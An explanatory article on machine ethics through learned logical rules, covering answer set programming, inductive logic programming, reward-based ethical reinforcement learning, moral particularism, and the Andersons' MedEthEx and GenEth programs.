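# Machine ethics through learned logical rules: training an agent whose ethical constraints can be inspected

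## What is a learned ethical rule, and why would anyone want one?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents behave ethically. An artificial agent is a system, such as a robot or a chatbot, that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. In one line of work, the agent learns its ethical constraints as explicit logical rules from examples or feedback, so a programmer does not have to write them all. Researchers hope that people can then read, dispute and correct the constraints.

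Suppose a household robot fetches things for a family and follows this rule: hand over an object if asked, unless the object is dangerous and a child is present. The rule takes two lines in logical notation.

```
hand_over(X) ← asked_for(X), not exception(X)
exception(X) ← dangerous(X), child_present
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The names `asked_for`, `dangerous` and `child_present` are predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of a situation. X is a variable that stands for any object, so the same two lines cover cups, knives and everything else in the kitchen. Each line is a clause, with its conclusion to the left of the arrow and its conditions to the right. The exception has its own predicate because this notation allows "not" in front of a single predicate but not in front of a group of them.

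That "not" is negation as failure, which Cropper and Dumančić (2020) define in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*: `not p` holds whenever the program cannot prove p, even if p is true. If the robot has received no fact about a child, the program treats the room as free of children, even when a child is there and a dirty camera kept the robot from detecting them.

Negation also makes exceptions possible. If someone asks for the bread knife, the program concludes that the robot should hand it over. If we then add the fact that a child has walked in, the program no longer reaches that conclusion, even though its rules haven't changed. Logicians call such a system "non-monotonic" because new facts can cancel old conclusions, which never happens in classical logic. A default rule is one that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it, and *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub,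 Costantini and Lisi, 2020) treats it as common ground that ethical rules are default rules. Exceptions can have exceptions too. Adding `not adult_supervising` to the end of the second line allows the robot to pass the knife to a parent who is teaching a child to cook.

Researchers often write such rules in answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming language whose solver lists the consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. A program may have one answer set, several or none. If the robot has the two clauses "hand it over unless you call an adult" and "call an adult unless you hand it over", the solver returns two answer sets, one for each course of action. A clause with nothing to the left of the arrow is a constraint. For example, `← hand_over(X), dangerous(X), child_present` removes every answer set in which all three conditions hold.

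The same rule can also take the form of norms, meaning obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, writes the obligation to do p as O p, and the permission not to do p when q holds as P(¬p | q). On one reading of this pair, the obligation still applies when q holds, so a robot that withholds the knife commits a violation, though an understandable one. Alcaraz adopts the other reading, which treats q as an exception. The two norms then reduce to "(not q) → O p", and withholding the knife when q holds violates nothing. If someone penalises the robot for each violation, the choice of reading determines whether it is penalised for withholding the knife.

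### Behaving well and representing ethics

A robot could keep knives away from children without containing a rule about it, since its manufacturer might fit a gripper that cannot hold a blade. The field still describes this difference using the categories in the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which adult humans are the standard example, also have consciousness,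 intentionality and free will.

Moor thinks the field should aim for explicit agents, which act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He argues that implicit agents are not enough for increasingly autonomous machines and that full agents might never exist. Because people disagree about ethics, he also suggests that asking a robot to justify its decisions shows more than comparing them with human decisions. A robot with a gripper that cannot hold knives has no justification to offer, whereas a robot with the two-line rule can at least cite the clause it applied.

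Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's test requires inspecting the machine's internal logic, which regulators usually cannot do. Under their own test, which does not require this access, an agent is explicitly ethical in a given choice if the best available theory of its behaviour identifies certain actions as the ethical ones and nobody can guarantee that it will always take them. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner near a toddler and a flight of stairs. If the maker can prove that the cleaner will never push the toddler down the stairs, it is an implicit agent, and a failure is a product defect, as with a toaster that electrocutes someone. If the maker can only show that the cleaner takes toddlers into account and generally avoids pushing them, it is an explicit agent.

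By that standard, the household robot would return to implicit status once someone proved that its rule always binds it. This may be sensible for assigning legal liability, but it suits the present purpose less well, because learned rules are meant to make the agent's internal logic readable. Whether the agent holds a constraint that a person can find and examine is closer to Moor's question than to theirs.

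### Writing rules, learning behaviour, learning rules

The oldest way to build an explicit agent is to write its rules by hand, which the literature calls the top-down approach. Programmers translate a moral theory or a professional code into logic. According to the thesis chapter *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, this approach makes the agent's knowledge readable and allows formal verification, a mathematical check that behaviour stays within the stated rules. But rules can conflict. In the chapter's example, a drone can intercept only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military arsenal. A rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the country's defences both apply, so someone must have ranked them beforehand. Fixed rules also cannot adapt when what a society accepts changes. Exceptions are laborious too. Alcaraz observes that finding the reasons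 that switch a norm off, and the further reasons that switch it back on, may be harder than writing the norm.

In the bottom-up approach, an agent learns behaviour from data or experience without being given rules. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (it holds a knife, a child stands in the doorway), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's mapping from states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the largest total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The agent learns how much reward its action earned, but is not told which action was correct. To make such an agent ethical, researchers mostly adjust the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*,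 a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and 8 that modify the policy function, with some overlap.

If the robot gains 10 points for each delivery and loses 100 whenever it hands a knife to a child, it will probably learn not to hand knives to children. But it stores what it learned as a table of estimated scores or the weights of a neural network, and the reason for the behaviour doesn't appear in either. A single score can also hide what went wrong. *Background knowledge and State of the Art* describes a system whose ethical reward measures how close the agent comes to the behaviour of an average human. An agent that completely ignores one value and honours the rest can earn the same score as an agent that honours all of them halfway. More data does not solve this problem. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking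 Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, cite Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments and predicted such judgments accurately but still showed systematic biases.

Hybrid systems try to combine readable rules with learning. Some learn the rules themselves. Dyoub and colleagues, for example, start from hand-written background knowledge in ASP and use a learning program to add the missing detailed rules from cases that a trainer has judged. Others hold the rules in a separate component beside a learned policy. In GRACE, the architecture of Jahn and colleagues, one module reasons about which types of action are permissible, a second picks the most effective action among those, and a guard blocks anything else. GRACE learns its rules from feedback by a moral judge, the person, group or program that tells the agent when it acted wrongly and why. For anyone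 who wants to inspect the agent, whether the system produces readable rules matters more than whether it is called hybrid or bottom-up. The labels are used loosely, and *Background knowledge and State of the Art* classifies a system that learns logical rules from ethicists' decisions as bottom-up.

### How a program learns a rule

The main technique for learning rules directly is inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that returns logical rules. Cropper and Dumančić describe its three inputs: background knowledge B, which holds facts and definitions; positive examples E⁺, for which the conclusion should be true; and negative examples E⁻, for which it should be false. The program searches for a set of clauses, called a hypothesis H, that is complete and consistent. H is complete if B and H together entail every positive example, and consistent if they entail no negative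 example.

Here are four invented verdicts on what the household robot should do. It should hand over scissors on request when no child is present, and a cup on request when a child is present. It should not hand over a knife on request when a child is present, or a cup that nobody asked for.

| Hand over the object if… | Result |
|---|---|
| someone asked | Entails the knife case: inconsistent |
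| someone asked and it is not dangerous | Misses the scissors: incomplete |
| someone asked and no child is present | Misses the requested cup: incomplete |
| someone asked, unless it is dangerous and a child is present | Complete and consistent |
| someone asked, and either it is dangerous or a child is present, but not both | Complete and consistent |

The last candidate is absurd because it would make the robot refuse a cup to an adult who is alone in the house, yet it fits all four verdicts as well as the sensible rule does. A fifth verdict would eliminate it. A preference for short hypotheses, which many ILP systems have, would also eliminate it, because the absurd rule needs six conditions when written as clauses and the sensible one needs four. ILP systems also need limits on which predicates may appear in a clause and how often, because without such limits the space of possible rules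 is infinite.

Real verdicts are noisier than these, so most systems look for a hypothesis that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. Aleph, a widely used ILP system, by default scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones. In ethics, some of the noise will be honest disagreement between the people who gave the verdicts, and counting examples provides no way to distinguish that disagreement from error.

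### The advocates' case, and the price

Dyoub and colleagues begin their argument with codes of conduct. A company's code for customer service requires honesty, confidentiality and empathy, but no intermediate rules connect those words to what a chatbot should type to a particular customer. Experts can hardly write a detailed rule for every situation in advance, though they can judge cases as they come up. Jahn and colleagues make the same point with an imagined AI therapist, which has to keep confidences but also recognise when a risk of self-harm requires disclosure. They consider an exhaustive rulebook for that job infeasible.

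Judged cases are scarce, and advocates of ILP point out that it needs few of them. Cropper and Dumančić report that ILP can often induce a rule from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. This is possible in the household example because the vocabulary and the preference for short rules greatly narrowed the possible rules before any case was judged. These 2020 papers also compare ILP with statistical models that need a large training set for each task. Large language models can now pick up a pattern from a few examples too, so readability is the stronger argument for ILP.

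Suppose the robot refuses to hand a blunt butter knife to a grandmother because her grandson is in the room. Her family could complain about a learned policy and hope that retraining helps, but with the two-line rule they can find the clause responsible, dispute it, and add an exception for blunt objects, and everyone can see what changed. Dyoub and colleagues would also have ethicists approve automatically generated rules by consensus before an agent uses them. They cite an experiment in which participants could not work out a relational concept from the data on their own, but applied it correctly once they had the definition that an ILP system had produced. This is good evidence that people can use a learned rule, but the experiment did not test the harder task of deciding whether a rule is morally right or covers what it should.

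An ILP system is limited by its vocabulary, because it builds its rules from the predicates it receives. Cropper and Dumančić describe this reliance on hand-crafted background knowledge as a common criticism of ILP. If the household robot lacks `child_present`, the scissors and the knife become the same case, a dangerous object that someone asked for, but with opposite verdicts. No rule in the remaining vocabulary can be both complete and consistent, however many examples the family supplies. Some systems can invent new predicates, but in this example they would have to define them from the old ones, which do not contain the missing fact. Adding every conceivable predicate would not solve the problem either, because the space of possible rules grows with the vocabulary and irrelevant predicates make learning worse.

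A predicate is also either true or false, while danger comes in degrees. So does fairness, which is why *Background knowledge and State of the Art* argues for continuous measures over "fair" or "unfair". Somebody has to decide whether a bread knife, a hot cup of tea or a bottle of pills counts as `dangerous`. Alcaraz's thesis calls the rules that settle such questions constitutive norms. Under these norms, one thing counts as another in a given context. For example, taking an item out of a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. Whoever writes the constitutive norm for `dangerous` makes part of the moral judgment before any learning starts, and reasonable parents would not all write it the same way.

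## What should count as ethical behaviour, and who decides?

A program that learns rules from verdicts needs someone to give the verdicts. In the household example, the robot learned from one family's opinions about knives, scissors and cups, and another family might have taught it different rules. An agent trained by reward also depends on people, because someone decides which actions earn points. Vishwanath and colleagues checked who made this decision in the reinforcement learning papers they reviewed, but most of the papers did not include this information. Among those they could classify, the designer or researcher decided in four, a human expert in three and the system's user in two.

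### Five standards a learner can match

One candidate is agreement among ethicists. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, argue that explicit principles drawn from such a consensus should guide autonomous systems, and their program learns its principles from cases that ethicists have judged. Ethicists can usually name the features of a case that influenced their judgement, which helps a program learn rules. But Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite several studies in which irrelevant factors swayed professional ethicists as much as lay people. If an ethicist is stricter about scissors just after judging a case about a knife, a learning program cannot detect the lapse and treats the stricter verdict like any other.

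A project can also appoint a single moral judge and train the agent on that judge's corrections. This settles who decides, but it fails when the judge has a stake in the outcome. For example, a father might have a robot report what his teenage daughter writes to her friends. If he is also the robot's moral judge, he may never correct it for spying. Psychologists call part of this problem motivated blindness, an unconscious failure to notice unethical behaviour in oneself or others.

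Observed conduct is easier to collect than verdicts. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from what people do the reward they seem to be pursuing. But people often behave badly. Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

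Asking people what they prefer avoids some of this, since many people endorse better conduct than they practise. The Moral Machine, for instance, is an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. But a population may not have a single preference. Suppose a child asks the household robot for a knife, and three adults rank the robot's options as follows.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
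|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | hand it over | call an adult | refuse |
| Father | call an adult | refuse | hand it over |
| Grandmother | refuse | hand it over | call an adult |

Two of the three prefer handing it over to calling an adult, two prefer calling an adult to refusing, and two prefer refusing to handing it over, so each option loses to another by a majority. In *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis on moral machines, Stenseke (2025) points to the general result behind such cases, Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a complete ranking and also meet three modest conditions: an option that everyone prefers to another must rank above it, no single voter may dictate the result, and the order of two options must not depend on a third. Stenseke concludes that any machine built on a vote will violate some reasonable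 condition, but not that voting is pointless.

Finally, designers can build the standard into the agent's training environment. Two of the papers in the review by Vishwanath and colleagues use a vegan version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Others use a "public civility game", in which agents find rubbish in their way and should take it to a bin instead of throwing it at one another. Leaving the ghosts alone shows that an agent can obey a restriction, but not that the restriction is ethical. The reviewers warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around the moral sensitivities of whoever wrote the software.

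### What people value and what they can defend

All five standards are based on what somebody thinks, does or wants. Kim and colleagues argue that "values" can mean either what people in fact prefer or principles that someone can reasonably defend, and that we find out about the two in different ways. We can learn people's preferences by observing them, but observation cannot show that a principle is justified, because no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever those values are, would make an argument from observed values valid, but that premise would itself need a defence.

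Rules learned by ILP also depend on the ethicist's judgments. The training examples record what the ethicist judged to be right, so a complete and consistent hypothesis matches those judgments. It matches what is right only if the judgments were right.

Kim and colleagues propose a division of labour. Ethical theory supplies a principle, the principle yields a "test proposition" about a planned action, and observation tells us whether that proposition is true. Their main example is a generalisation principle in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. Let C(a) be agent a's reasons and A(a) the action they are meant to justify. The plan passes only if this holds:

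```
◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )
```

The symbol ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe what follows, P means that it is physically possible, and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons as justifying the action. The formula means that a must be able to rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while a's own reasons still applied. Suppose I steal a watch from a shop display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and I could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails the test. Whether shops would react like that is a factual question, which one could investigate by asking shopkeepers.

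Popular opinion still matters under this scheme, but only as evidence. In some places drivers expect others to push in from a side street without waiting for a gap, but the same move causes accidents where nobody expects it. The designer of a self-driving car can use a survey to find out what local drivers expect, then apply a separate principle about maximising welfare to decide what the car should do.

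This improves on copying Tay's correspondents because it gives a reason for throwing some data away, but someone still has to decide which principles to use. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to prove theirs, and a utilitarian or a follower of Aristotle would pick others. A defender of the Andersons could add that philosophers also test principles against judgments about cases, and drop a principle that gives monstrous answers. If so, expert verdicts are part of the justification for any principle, although they can't be all of it.

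### The theory inside a technical choice

Designers take positions in moral philosophy even when they never mention it. The robot described earlier earns 10 points per delivery and loses 100 for handing a knife to a child. If doing so once made eleven extra deliveries possible, the robot would gain 10 points overall, ignoring discounting. Under this scheme, enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh any wrong. This is close to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an action is right.

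The designer can instead impose a hard constraint by adding a shield, a component that blocks any action that would break the constraint, however many deliveries the action would allow. This resembles deontology, the family of ethical theories based on duties. It also shares a familiar drawback of those theories, since the robot will refuse scissors even to a child who needs them to free a choking dog from its lead.

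Weighing duties follows a third tradition, from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that each always counts but can be outweighed by another. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons observe that no single-principle theory of right action is generally accepted, which is a good reason to start from several. Their method compares two actions by duty differentials, which measure how much more one action satisfies a given duty than the other. If refusing the knife scores 2 on preventing harm and handing it over scores −2, the differential in favour of refusing is 4. The differential for respecting the person's wishes might be −2. A learned principle specifies which combinations of differentials make one action preferable.

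That last step goes further than Ross did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross thought that exceptionless principles were available for the separate duties but saw no use in trying to formulate them for what one should do overall. A program that learns thresholds from cases is an attempt to formulate those overall principles, which he left to judgment.

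These are only tendencies. In most households, a penalty of a million points would work like a constraint, and Kim and colleagues treat maximising welfare as a duty that applies only among actions that pass their other tests. The labels also depend partly on how reviewers classify papers. Vishwanath and colleagues counted a paper as deontological if it wrote down norms, even if the agent then maximised a score, and as consequentialist if it mentioned no such rules. They placed about a dozen papers in each group and four under virtue ethics.

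In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) draw on virtue ethics, which puts character first, to criticise both of the larger groups. They argue that encoded duties are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change, and that obeying them builds no lasting habits. They also repeat the familiar complaint that a single reward number hides moral trade-offs, and add that it encourages the agent to pursue the number itself. They would rather train dispositions that persist when the agent's incentives or company change. One could test for this by training an agent to be honest where honesty is rewarded, then reversing the incentives and measuring how often it is still honest.

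Among their suggested tools is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which other researchers had tried in a game inspired by *Papers, Please*. The designer writes down a "virtue prior" π₀, a rough template of how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and training maximises

```
J(θ) = E[R] − λL
```

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, E[R] is the expected reward, L is the average squared distance between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets how much that distance matters. As λ rose, the agent took the honest action more often.

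Ghasemi and Crowley's complaint about single numbers is fair, but their own J(θ) is a single number. They acknowledge this problem and ask whether any method of this kind can avoid it. Their complaint about rules is less convincing. A shield blocks the same actions whatever the incentives are, so it does rather well on their own test of durability, at least until someone removes it. Their proposed architecture also keeps a "deontic guard" in front of everything else. Whoever writes π₀ has decided what honesty looks like, so π₀ is also a standard built in by a designer. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own, so whether trained dispositions would last is still an open question.

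### Can moral knowledge go into rules?

Everything so far assumes that ethical knowledge can be written as principles. Philosophers called generalists think moral judgment depends on principles, and particularists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two kinds of principle. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain type is wrong overall, so every broken promise is wrong. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise only counts against an act, but it always does so, even when other reasons favour the act.

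Particularists doubt both. They hold that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third, which they call the holism of reasons. It is normally considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but if he is sweating from torturing a prisoner, his discomfort is no reason to wipe it. The same is true of reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to think it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think it is blue.

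The consequences of moral particularism for rule learning depend on the version. The most radical version holds that there are no moral principles. A hypothesis that fits every judged case would then only summarise those cases and give no assurance about the next one, however many verdicts were collected. Richard Holton's milder version allows that each moral truth is explained by some principle but denies that any finite set explains them all, so a learner would keep meeting cases that need another clause and would never finish its program. A practical version holds that we ought not to follow principles even if some are true. On that view, binding an artificial agent to its rules would be a mistake even if the rules were true.

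A perfect fit to the training cases cannot refute any of these. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect. This implies that some true generalisation links the ordinary facts to the moral ones, even if it is only a huge list of situations joined by "or". Neither side calls such a list a principle, because it explains nothing and is full of irrelevant detail. An ILP system can produce the same sort of list by writing one clause per positive example, and can therefore fit any set of verdicts, provided its vocabulary can distinguish the cases. A short program that kept giving the right answer in new cases would be much better evidence for generalism.

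Holism does cause problems for some formats. If a principle consists of minimum values for duty differentials, satisfying a duty more can never count against an action. To judge the torturer's case correctly, someone has to score wiping the victim's brow as zero for kindness before the learner sees the case, so a person has already made the difficult moral judgement.

Default rules cope better, because they can switch a reason off:

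```
wipe_brow(P) ← sweating(P), not torturing(P)
```

This is a rule, even though the sweat of P, a person, matters in one case and not in another, as the holist says it should. Generalists have made the same reply in the philosophical debate, arguing that reasons may vary from case to case in a way that follows a pattern. On one reading, Kant thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when the happiness and the way of getting it are morally permissible, and otherwise counts for nothing. Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, built a theory of reasons on default logic, including cases where one default cancels another or sets its priority. He used it to examine the argument from holism to particularism made by Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist. Schroeder, in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, goes further and argues that moral claims are holistic because they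 are general.

Particularists reply that it is not obvious where a principle's list of exceptions stops. The principle that a promise is a reason to do what one promised needs an exception for promises to do something immoral, then another for promises made under duress. Particularists also object that the exceptions are a different kind of thing from the reason. My promise counts in favour of my acting, while the absence of duress only allows the promise to count. A logical clause lists both as conditions, so a robot that reports its whole clause as its reasons wrongly includes the absence of duress among them.

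Default rules therefore answer the argument from holism, but not Holton's worry. Some generalists respond to that worry by arguing that nobody could acquire moral skill unless the relevant reasons, and the things that cancel them, were finite in number and fairly regular. Critics reply that this exaggerates how far anyone's moral skill extends to truly novel situations. The dispute matters somewhat less for a household robot, because its task is narrow and, as Stenseke points out, a machine can respond only to what its design, resources and surroundings let it register. With a fixed list of predicates, the robot will draw finitely many distinctions whichever side is right. But particularism gives the robot's builders a reason to expect that some of the distinctions it cannot draw will matter.

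### When ethicists disagree

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They expect this to leave plenty of decisions that machines can make, since we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Stenseke gives this some support, arguing that the main ethical theories agree far more often than thought experiments suggest, because philosophers design thought experiments to make the theories disagree.

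However, a machine already at work cannot abstain. In one of the Andersons' examples, a car can either take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, or leave the driver in charge. If ethicists split over a case, a car that declines to decide leaves the driver in charge, which is what one side recommended. The Andersons also say that staying awake instead of going to sleep is an ethical choice for a machine, since it uses energy and shortens the system's life. Kaas, in *Raising Ethical Machines*, makes a similar point about care robots, which could cause harm by inaction if they recharge at the wrong moment.

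The position is more defensible as advice to keep machines out of areas where experts are divided, or to have them hand contested cases to a person. Ethicists who disagree about whether a robot should override a patient's refusal of medicine might all agree that it should call a nurse. But then they need to agree on the fallback, and somebody has to secure that agreement for each setting, including the night shift when no nurse answers. Handing over contested cases also requires recognising them. The Andersons let a learned principle make provisional determinations about cases that no ethicist has judged, and nothing in the principle marks which of those cases ethicists would dispute. A count of dissenting votes on the training cases would help a little, but the Andersons do not specify how many dissenters make a disagreement genuine or who gets a vote.

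Kaas goes much further, arguing from the problems with rules that every top-down approach is fundamentally limited and that reinforcement learning suits machine ethics better. He says explicit rules are rigid because they leave a machine unable to act in situations that nobody explicitly accounted for. In his doctoral thesis, *Implementing machine ethics* (2022), he describes the alternative as raising ethical machines, somewhat as one raises a child. People respond to what the machine does, and its behaviour improves without anyone having to state the principle.

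Rigidity is a serious objection to a hand-written rulebook, but a weaker one to learned rules with variables and exceptions, which apply to unseen cases as long as the vocabulary covers them. It is also unclear whether a learner without rules is any less rigid. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could sort moral cases without principles, but Guarini, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, trained simple networks on such cases and came away doubtful. He argues that short contributory standards are still useful for stating in what respects cases are alike. If particularists are right that a feature's role in one case guarantees nothing about its role in the next, a reward-trained policy that extrapolates from past feedback is as vulnerable as a rule.

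Someone has to supply the feedback when a machine is raised like a child, so the choice between ethicists, a judge, the public and a designer remains, and the result is harder to inspect. Kaas's own thesis raises a further difficulty for the comparison with children. He holds that machines derive their abilities from us and lack the normative commitments that humans have, and he warns against moral complacency in relying on them where a situation calls for considered human judgment. A well-raised child can eventually tell her parents that they are wrong, but on Kaas's account it is hard to see what would lead a machine to do that unless somebody had rewarded it for doing so.

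## How can a principle be learned from experts' verdicts on cases?

Between 2006 and 2014, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, published a series of programs that take an ethicist's verdicts on particular cases and return a general principle that fits those verdicts. For the first program, MedEthEx, they fixed the relevant duties in advance. Its successor, GenEth, also works out the duties through a dialogue with the ethicist.

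### Four verdicts on refused treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents MedEthEx, which advises health workers on one kind of dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment the worker recommended, the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. For a refusal to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand their situation well enough and be sufficiently free of outside pressure, pain and irrational fear. Accepting may also allow no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may forgo no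 benefit, some benefit or a large one. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

The program learned from four of the cases. The last column of the table lists the duty differentials, which are the better action's scores minus the worse action's, in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| The patient refuses… | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
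| a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| simple surgery on a growth that has ruined his social life, apparently out of depression | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

In the antibiotic case, for example, accepting scores (−2, −2, 2) and trying again scores (2, 2, −1). Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and turns a positive example into a negative one. The program then searched for clauses that cover all four positive examples and none of the four negative ones, where a clause covers a case if the case meets all its conditions. It found these:

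```
harm ≥ −4, benefit ≥ −4, autonomy ≥ 3
harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1
harm ≥ 1,  benefit ≥ −4, autonomy ≥ −2
harm ≥ −4, benefit ≥ 3,  autonomy ≥ −2
```

"Harm" is short for the differential on preventing harm. One action is preferable to another if the differentials satisfy at least one line. A bound of −4 has no effect because no differential can be lower. Under this rule, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit.

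The right answers came from the writings of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The four clauses also give the right answers in the other 14 cases, but 12 of those answers follow from the assumption that satisfying a duty more never counts against an action. For example, if a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less serious consequences for the patient, which settles eight of the cases. The assumption doesn't settle the remaining two, in which accepting a less than autonomous refusal allows harm but forgoes no benefit, but the program got both right.

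Anderson and colleagues also read the clauses as support for Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, because a small harm is enough to justify trying again but a small benefit is not. However, in all 18 cases harm and benefit both favour trying again, and only autonomy favours accepting. The ethicists never had to choose between preventing harm and doing good, so their verdicts provide no basis for ranking the two when they conflict. Suppose one action prevents severe harm, another brings a large benefit, and they are equal on autonomy. The differentials (4, −4, 0) satisfy the third clause and their reverse, (−4, 4, 0), satisfies the fourth, so each action comes out preferable to the other.

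### Why not give each duty a weight?

A simpler method would be to multiply each score by a weight for its duty, add the results and choose the action with the higher total. The Andersons had used totals in their first program, Jeremy, which followed the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and which the project's website, Machine Ethics, dates to 2004. For each person affected, Jeremy multiplied an estimate of pleasure, from −2 to 2, by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and it recommended the action with the largest sum. The Andersons moved on because most ethicists think a utilitarian theory like this can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five.

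Adding up several duties is a different proposal, since rights can have a weight of their own. Anderson and colleagues reject it on the grounds that linear weights cannot express how the duties are related. They do not spell out the proof in that article, but their four training cases are enough to supply one. Let h, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. For the better action to have the higher total, the weights must satisfy:

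```
antibiotic:     −4h − 4b + 3a > 0,   so h + b < ¾a
chemotherapy:    2h + 2b − 2a > 0,   so h + b > a
```

No positive value of a allows both. A negative value fails too. The virus case requires a > b and the surgery case requires b > a/2, so a must be greater than a/2, which is true only if a is positive. Therefore, no set of weights reproduces the four verdicts.

The trouble comes from the scale. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, but it scores only one step above a confused one. If it scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 5, 3 and 4 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. A defender of the Andersons could fairly reply that a score of +8 is just the rule "always accept a fully autonomous refusal", written as a number and harder to read. Readability is a good reason to prefer clauses, but it doesn't show that duties can't be weighed against each other.

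Anderson and Anderson also favored ILP because its rules are readable. Their later GenEth paper compares it with two other machine learning methods. Support vector machines can fit non-linear patterns but provide almost no explanation of their results. Decision trees are readable, but a tree learned from the GenEth driving cases below yields a rule that is less clear than ILP's and covers fewer new cases. With ILP, someone can trace an action to the clause that selected it, and the clause to the case it came from.

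### Learning which duties matter

MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed range of scores for each, so its builders had already decided what was ethically relevant. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) moved towards learning the features of a dilemma and the duties themselves through a dialogue with ethicists. (A prima facie duty, in Ross's sense, is one that other duties can outweigh.) GenEth, a tool that grew out of this work, starts with no features, duties or scores. It assumes only that ethically relevant features exist, that they come in degrees, and that for each one there is a duty to increase or reduce it.

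An earlier paper on GenEth by Anderson and Anderson describes one such dialogue, about whether a system that reminds patients to take their medicine should notify an overseer when a patient refuses. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, and the ethicist says that the system should notify the overseer. GenEth prompts the ethicist to name what makes the difference. The ethicist enters "harm", and the program infers a duty to minimise it.

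In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says not to notify. The feature here is "benefit". Since the better action lacks this feature, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist rejects. The program switches to a duty to maximise benefit, but then the better action does worse on the only duty that applies, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for another feature that favours not notifying. The ethicist supplies respect for autonomy.

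A third case has the same features, but the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist says to notify. Because the scale has only one degree of benefit, the second and third cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist can change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale, and widens the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. The program then learns that the system should notify if doing so prevents harm or secures a large benefit. Anderson and Anderson consider this a rediscovery of the MedEthEx principle, since the two give equivalent answers for this dilemma. The match does not extend to MedEthEx's first clause, because this dialogue never distinguished fully autonomous refusals from other refusals.

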